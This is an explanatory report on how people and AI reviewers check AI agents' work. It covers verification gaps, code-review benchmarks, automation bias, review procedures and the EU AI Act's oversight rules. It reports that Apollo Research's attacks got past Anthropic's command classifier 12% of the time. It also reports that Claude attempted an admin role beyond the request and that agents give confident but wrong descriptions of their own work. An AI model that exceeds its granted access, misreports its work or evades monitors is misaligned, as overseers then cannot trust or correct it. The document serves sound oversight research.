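Even in pure mathematics, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The faulty version uses "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof.

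A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone correctly requires positive numbers but also requires c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ is bigger than cⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the file could still have the title "Fermat's Last Theorem".

OpenAI's release contained a milder form of this mismatch. About 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code verified the main result.

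Checking the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Just to understand the statement, a reviewer has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, because Lean would have rejected a proof of a false theorem, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that would make the theorem weaker.

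Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 13 million lines of Lean code and asked Xena's author to look at it. The author, whose computer ran out of memory, declined to vouch for the result until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Proofs about ordinary software have the same limitation. Even if a proof showed that the billing function adds up all approved charges for every possible list of charges, the function could still ignore refunds if the formal statement didn't mention them. People may also miss such a gap, since the programmers who judged AI-written assertions recognised only about half of the incorrect ones.

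### How many bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can read the request along with the work, so it can notice problems that no rule or test covers. Its approval is weaker evidence than a proof, and the more often it misses defects, the weaker that evidence is.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,000 code changes in 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that a person had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change became part of the software, and the other half were found only afterwards.

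In its five highest-ranked comments, the best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A model released five months earlier found 47.7% overall, so such figures go out of date quickly.

These percentages cover only bugs that somebody eventually found, and they don't measure false alarms. The best reviewer made about six comments per change, but the benchmark records only whether one of them matched the known bug. A developer would have to read the other comments too, and they could be useful or a waste of time.

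Performance fell by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from a large company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files or of the project, or running the program. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop.

The AI reviewers opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described what the condition was supposed to do. An AI reviewer may therefore accept an agent's confident description of its own faulty work as evidence that the work is correct.

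### Defects that have already passed the tests

Shen and colleagues set a harder problem by giving AI reviewers 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed SWE-bench's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to the corrected labels. Three Claude models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the code and run their own tests.

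| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches rejected, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 |
| | Medium | 26 | 2 |
| | High | 25 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 |
| | Medium | 33 | 3 |
| | High | 27 | 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 |
| | Medium | 35 | 7 |
| | High | 28 | 4 |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. Opus at high effort had a sensitivity of about 1.7 and a criterion of about 0.7, so it could distinguish correct patches from wrong ones fairly well but was heavily biased towards accepting them. The instructions may partly explain this bias, since they limited rejection to patches with an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Some acceptances may also have been right, because many of the failed tests required more than the problem report described.

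A check like this is still useful. If about 17% of incoming patches are wrong, as in the Django part of the benchmark, a review by Opus at high effort would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted to about 9%, at 12 cents per review. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product runs an AI review on every code upload, so they had little reason to make such reviews look weak.

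More effort helped, at least up to a point. At the lower settings, Opus and Sonnet sometimes answered without reasoning first, and they approved every patch they reviewed this way. Opus also seemed to remember many of the official fixes from its training. Given only the problem reports, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the reports didn't already contain. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its reasoning relied on such a memory, and 46% otherwise. The patches where it relied on memory may have been harder to judge, but the result gives no reason to think that knowing the official fix made its reviews stricter.

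Farrag found far fewer misses, with six other AI reviewers accepting only about 1% of buggy short programs. Much of the difference is probably because Farrag's buggy programs failed their tests, whereas Shen and colleagues deliberately chose patches that had passed. A company that runs tests before an AI review should expect results closer to those of Shen and colleagues, because the tests will already have removed the easy errors.

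Farrag's study also shows how much a false rejection rate depends on the benchmark's labels. When the AI reviewers had to explain their verdict and propose a fix, they rejected 16% of the programs that the audited benchmark labelled correct. Farrag then investigated the rejected programs and found that many were defective. In 29 of 39 newly confirmed cases, an AI reviewer had already named the defect. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to 5.9%. The true rate may be somewhat different, because Farrag looked mainly at programs that the reviewers had rejected, and correcting those labels could only improve the reviewers' score.

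### When people read the AI's review first

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. Half of the bugs were ones people had caught, and the AI caught 64.2% of the other half, so the combined figure is the average of 100% and 64.2%. This assumes that people working with the AI would still catch every bug they had caught without it.

An earlier experiment casts doubt on that assumption. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years' experience reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. They wrote 24 reviews from scratch and 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, an older model. For another 24, they started from a list of all the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

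GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, while developers working alone found a median of 50%. If developers given the AI's review had also searched as well as those working alone, and the two sets of findings had overlapped only by chance, they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). They actually found a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone.

This may be because developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points and mostly commented on the lines it had picked out. Across all reviews, developers who started from GPT-4's comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those who started from scratch. The developers who started from GPT-4's comments reported more problems, an average of 11.8 instead of 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers gave GPT-4's extra points an average severity of 1.6 out of 3, compared with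 2.2 for the planted problems. One serious bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

The AI's reviews saved no time and didn't make the developers more confident. Even developers given the complete list took as long as those who started from scratch, because they had to check each point against the code. They usually kept all the planted problems, so a stronger AI reviewer would probably raise the number of bugs caught. But a person who checks only what the AI flags adds little protection against the bugs the AI misses.

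### Judgements without an answer key

Researchers can measure a code reviewer against tests and known bugs, but research proposals have neither. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

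Experts often disagree about which proposal is better, so a model's "error" in judging proposals may be a defensible opinion. An AI reviewer's approval of a marketing plan or research direction may therefore be much weaker evidence of quality than its approval of code.

### How far two checks overlap

To see whether people catch what an automated check misses, we can use Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic also ran the commands past its classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. It reports that the classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that people did not block. People blocked 143, including six of the 116 that the classifier missed.

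| | People blocked | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked 13.6% of all commands. If the two checks had been independent, people would have blocked the same share of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 16. They blocked six, or 5%. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Some of those commands may have looked harmless to both.

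The classifier and the testers together stopped 943 commands (89.6%), while the classifier alone stopped 89.0%. Even if their errors had been independent, the combined figure would have been only about 90.5%, because the testers caught so few commands. More attentive people might add much more, though probably less than they would if their errors were independent of the classifier's.

The comparison doesn't include false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but that depends on how many of those blocks were justified.

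Results from real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

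Deliberate attacks can also get past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to do this, and 12% succeeded. The success rate fell to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's environment.

### Why this does not extend to unstated needs

These results make it likely that software can protect a user from dangerous commands better than a tired person who clicks through prompts. The block rate of Anthropic's classifier stayed the same however long the session lasted, while people's fell. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. These dangers are unusually easy to define. Almost every user wants to avoid accidental deletions and leaked passwords, so Anthropic can use one definition for everybody. The command and its context also usually contain the evidence needed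 to recognise the danger.

Unstated needs are a different problem for automated checks. The accounts manager may want disputed invoices left out of the total but not have told anyone. Even a classifier that missed no details would have no standard to check the total against. An AI reviewer might infer the manager's preference from earlier spreadsheets, if it had access to them and the manager hadn't changed their mind. It could also ask, but then the manager would be supplying the missing standard.

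An incident at Anthropic shows how much automated checks depend on what people write in their requests. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier blocked this because the role didn't match the request. If the person had wanted read-only access but asked only for "billing access", and Claude had chosen a role that could also change payment details, the classifier would have had no mismatch to detect.

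## Ways of organising review

A reviewer who knows exactly what the requester wants can still approve a wrong total because they check the wrong thing, run out of time or defer to the agent. Companies can organise reviews to make these failures less likely. Researchers have tried few of the following procedures on agents' work, so much of the case for them comes from other fields.

| Procedure | Weakness it addresses | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
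|---|---|---|---|
| List requirements before reading the result | Generic checks, overlooked omissions | Agents' work, but only indirectly | A few minutes per task |
| Form an answer first | The AI's answer sways the reviewer | Medicine and other yes-or-no judgements | Repeating part of the work |
| Review the plan, not every action | Automatic approval of prompts | Usage data and failed agent runs | Errors made after planning |
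| Direct attention by stakes and reversibility | Too little time to check everything | Only proposed; tests on agents used confidence instead | Errors in work that nobody checks |
| Add a second reviewer | One person misses too much | Borrowed from radiology and software inspection | Twice the reviewing time |
| Plant known errors | Errors are rare and feedback is missing | Borrowed from security screening and cell labelling | Time spent on fake errors |
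| Audit at random | Nobody knows how many errors get through | Statistics and tests on AI answers | No protection for unaudited work |

### Listing requirements before reading the result

A written list can help a reviewer focus on what the task requires rather than on generic checks. Before opening the result, the reviewer reads the request and writes a line for each requirement, then adds the assumptions the agent would have to make. For the billing function, one line would be "refunds reduce the balance".

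The list should help most with omissions, which accounted for 76 of the 101 defective fixes in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*.

Writing the list from the request is safer than copying it from the agent's own checks. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on software that grew over several stages. Of the stages where the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion (a condition the finished feature has to meet), 45% still failed the benchmark's tests. The researchers examined 60 failed stages and found that the first unmet expectation was explicit in the written specifications in 34 and implied in 12. In the other 14, it followed only from the existing code, so a reviewer would have had to know the project.

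A ready-made list of requirements and assumptions gave the best results in the interface experiments, but there seems to be no published experiment in which people wrote their own list before reviewing an agent's work. Writing one takes little enough effort to be worth trying anyway, although a reviewer with a list may pay less attention to anything missing from it.

### Forming an answer first

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer can avoid this by working out all or part of an answer before looking at the agent's.

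*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a stricter version in which nobody sees the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person decides the case, also without AI advice.

They simulated this procedure rather than running it live, by recombining judgements from earlier studies in which people diagnosed skin cancer, looked for deepfakes or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, among other tasks. The ten datasets contained over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points.

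The advantage comes from cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

| Final answer right after a disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Another person decides without advice | 71% | 47% |

In 1,000 cases, the AI would be right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in about 130. Bringing in another person gains about 78 right answers among the 210 and loses about 43 among the 130.

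The procedure therefore improves overall accuracy but is worse at stopping the AI's errors, which is the reviewer's job. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody checks further. A company that considers missed errors much worse than false alarms might do better to investigate every disagreement than to let one more vote settle it.

This approach also takes a lot of work. Across the datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed another person, and the first person had to judge every case from scratch. In the invoice job, that would mean reconciling all 400 documents by hand. The tasks also had yes-or-no answers, which are easy to compare, whereas two correct programs can look completely different. For an agent's work, a reviewer could more realistically work out a small part independently, such as one supplier's balance, though this is untested.

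### Reviewing plans and early results

When people review an agent's plan, one decision can replace many of the prompts that cause approval fatigue. People also seem to take plans more seriously than prompts, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often.

A good plan doesn't rule out later mistakes. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to find the first error in each of 95 failed agent runs. In 37 runs, the agent made that error while setting the scope or planning, and in the other 58 it came later. A reviewer checking the initial plan could probably have caught fewer than 37, because the planning category includes decisions that agents made partway through a run.

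Half of the faults arose in the first 18% of the run. This suggests stopping the agent early to check its first results, before it builds on a mistake. An early check helps catch a bad method that affects everything, but not a mistake on an unusual document later on. If the accounts manager had stopped the agent to check the first 72 documents, 18% of the folder, the agent would not yet have reached document 217.

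The trace can still help a reviewer find the error after a failure. In 72% of the failed runs, it contained evidence against the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence.

### Directing attention

A company could decide which actions its reviewers check by their stakes and reversibility, the criteria Partnership on AI proposes for automated monitoring. Its examples of high-stakes tasks include handling sensitive financial data and altering critical code, and its low-stakes examples include scheduling and summarising. In the invoice job, reviewers would check carefully before a payment goes out, but not before the agent saves a spreadsheet. No trial has shown that people catch more errors this way.

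Stakes show where an error would do the most harm, but not where one is likely. To estimate likelihood, a company could use the agent's stated confidence, or another model's. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) put one error into each agent run and allowed a single check per run. Checking the step in which a second model had the least confidence led to a repair 92% of the time on one test set and 65% on another. Checking a step picked at random led to a repair 42% and 40% of the time. The results for random checks suggest that the runs had only two or three steps to choose from, so finding an error among 50 steps could be much harder.

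Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much human review different agents would need to reach a chosen reliability. Sixteen agents answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and answers below a threshold would go to a human. The researchers set the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Reliability then works out as

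R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

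The difference between two agents can also depend on how finely they express confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold between them met the development target, so it could qualify only by sending every case to a human.

No humans reviewed these cases, and Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. Going by the published figures, only about 46% of the answers that Sonnet 5 would send for review were right before review. To reach 90%, the reviewer would have to correct about four in five of the wrong answers without spoiling any right ones. People in the silent-defect experiment resolved only 39% of the defects, though they didn't know which work was doubtful.

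Some arrangements depend on this assumption more than others. Sonnet 5's would still meet the target if only 68% of reviewed cases ended up right, while GPT-5.4's needs 80.5%, so it would just miss the target at 80%.

Routing by confidence also depends on the agent having lower confidence when it is wrong. If the invoice agent had high confidence in wrongly classifying document 217 as an ordinary invoice, the document's row would go through without review.

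### Adding a second reviewer

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and in formal software inspection, several people read the same code. A company could also have more than one person review the same piece of an agent's work.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 39% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is 0.61 × 0.61, or about 37%, so together they catch about 63%. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer catches 39 and the second adds 24. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing.

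Reviewers can miss the same defects even if they never speak to each other. Among the silent defects, people caught the billing defect nine times in 12 and the timetable defect only once. Applying the same calculation to each of the six defects separately and averaging gives 59%, a little less than 63%. At least one of two reviewers would catch the timetable defect only about 16% of the time, because almost everyone misses it.

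A second reviewer with different knowledge should help more than one with the same training. A second bookkeeper might also miss that only eight pallets arrived, while someone from the warehouse would know. The reviewers should also work separately. Developers who started from an AI's code review mostly looked at the parts of the code it had flagged, and a colleague's comments could have the same effect.

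Adding a second reviewer can also increase false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of good work and either can reject it alone, together they could reject up to 20% of it, or 19% if their false alarms are independent.

Comparing the errors two reviewers find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Software inspectors borrowed this method from ecologists, who use it to count wild animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so the 10 are probably about half of all errors, which makes about 20 in total. Together they found 16, leaving about four. If both tend to miss the same kinds of error, the true number is higher.

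### Planting known errors

Reviewers who rarely find an error may stop looking, and they seldom learn about the ones they missed. Airport security deals with this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then telling screeners whether they spotted the weapons. For agents' work, a manager could put known errors into copies of real outputs, mix the copies with normal work and reveal the errors after each review. Somebody has to make sure no faulty copy reaches a customer.

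In the closest experiment with people, on labelling blood cells, including more cancerous cells among the images with feedback led to fewer misses but more false alarms. There is less evidence on reviewing agents' work. A regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". If such alertness fades as fast as it seemed to in their experiment, a company would have to plant errors often.

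*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested AI reviewers and automated checks by planting 65 defects in scientific code. The reviewers and checks stopped 64 of them. No people took part, so the result provides little evidence about human vigilance, but two features of the test are worth copying.

The study included 69 changes without planted defects, which let the researchers count false alarms. They also recorded whether each rejection was for the planted defect, and 44 of the main AI reviewer's 46 rejections were. When they compared several models, most objections to the supposedly clean changes pointed to real weaknesses. A manager who plants errors should therefore have someone check apparent false alarms before blaming the reviewer.

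Measuring how well one person catches errors takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 39% of 50, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The score also applies only to the kinds of error the manager planted, so someone who catches every wrong sum may still enter a credit note as a charge.

### Auditing at random

After all these checks, a company still doesn't know how many wrong outputs it has accepted. The errors found by directed checks aren't representative, because reviewers looked where they expected problems. A random audit takes a random sample of accepted outputs and gives each a fresh review.

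Suppose 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong and the auditor catches 39% of errors. Each audited output then has a 0.78% chance of revealing an error, and the chance of finding at least one in n outputs is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.39)ⁿ

If one output in 50 is wrong, the chance that an audit finds at least one error is about 54% for 100 outputs and 90% for 300. An audit of 100 would therefore find nothing almost half the time. If the auditor caught every error, the chance for 100 outputs would be about 87%.

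On average, the audit of 300 would include six errors, and the auditor would find two or three of them. That gives an uncorrected error rate of 0.8%. Dividing by the auditor's hit rate of 39% corrects it to 2%. Planting errors is one way to estimate the hit rate.

More elaborate ways of choosing the sample may not be worth much trouble. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimated a model's score on a multiple-choice test from 200 checked answers. Simple random sampling would give a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. Grouping answers by the model's confidence and sampling each group in proportion to its size did slightly better, at 2.46 points, but taking equal numbers from each group increased the error to 4.56.

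*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) found that sending people the cases where AI judges disagreed was markedly worse than choosing cases at random. A rule that learned where human verdicts varied most reduced the human work by about 10%. Both papers cover estimating averages from AI answers or labels, not agents' multi-step work, but the statistics should carry over.

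An audit mainly measures how common errors are. If a company accepts 10,000 outputs of which 200 are wrong, an audit of 300 leaves about 194 of the wrong ones unexamined. The audit is useful if the company acts on the result, for instance by checking similar work or changing how it uses the agent.

### A full review of the invoice job

The accounts manager could combine several of these procedures as follows. The times are only illustrative.

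1. **Write down what the total should mean (10 minutes).** Before opening the spreadsheet, the manager notes that it should show what the company owes each supplier, leaving out disputed invoices. The manager then lists the kinds of document that might be in the folder and what each should do to the total. Invoices increase it, credit notes reduce it, and reminders and duplicate copies leave it unchanged.
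2. **Test the method (15 minutes).** The manager takes an old invoice for €1,200 and an old credit note for €1,200 from the same supplier and gives the agent only these two, with the original instructions. The balance should be zero. The agent reports €2,400, so it is adding credit notes instead of subtracting them.
3. **Find the affected documents (10 minutes).** The manager searches the folder for "credit" and its equivalents in the suppliers' languages, and looks through any scans that the search can't read. Document 217 turns up. Its row in the spreadsheet has a charge of €1,200.
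4. **Compare some balances with outside evidence (20 minutes).** For the ten largest suppliers and the one behind document 217, the manager writes down the balance on the supplier's own statement before looking at the agent's figure. The statement from document 217's supplier says €8,600 and the spreadsheet says €11,000. The difference is €2,400, twice the amount of the credit note.
5. **Look for other errors (15 minutes).** The manager compares 30 randomly chosen documents with their rows, then the blurriest scans. For the largest deliveries, the manager asks the warehouse what actually arrived.
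6. **Correct and recheck (10 minutes).** The agent changes the charge to a deduction. The manager compares the old and new spreadsheets to make sure that only this row and the totals that depend on it have changed.
7. **Approve the spreadsheet, but not the payments yet.** Payments are hard to reverse, so they get a separate approval. The manager keeps the two-document test for next month.

This takes about 80 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 20 minutes for opening every document.

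The test in step 2 works only if the old credit note resembles the new one. The agent might correctly subtract a credit note with a large heading and a minus sign, then add document 217 because it looks like an invoice. It might also treat the same document differently on another run, so a balance of zero would be reassuring but not conclusive.

Step 4 doesn't require the manager to think of credit notes. Bookkeepers who find an unexplained difference often halve it and look for an entry of that size, because an amount with the wrong sign throws the total off by twice its value. Here, halving the difference leads to the row for €1,200. But if the manager hadn't found document 217 and its supplier was not among the ten largest, step 4 would miss it too, and the random sample in step 5 would include it only 7.5% of the time.

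### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that reconciles invoices would normally fall outside it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

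- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

An additional rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise people's faces from a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is large because police and border authorities are likely users.

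Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, it takes effect with the Act's logging requirement, on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

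A legal duty to oversee doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an error. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch or a minimum time per case. It requires that people can remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since ChatGPT's errors misled even physicians with AI training. The same poor photograph could also mislead two people who separately confirm a face match.

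Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means to do so. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case and a stop button might be in this position. They recommend dividing oversight among people who correct individual outputs, people who monitor the system over many cases, and people who enforce the rules. The reviewer could then report having too little time, and someone else would have the authority to reduce the workload or withdraw the system.
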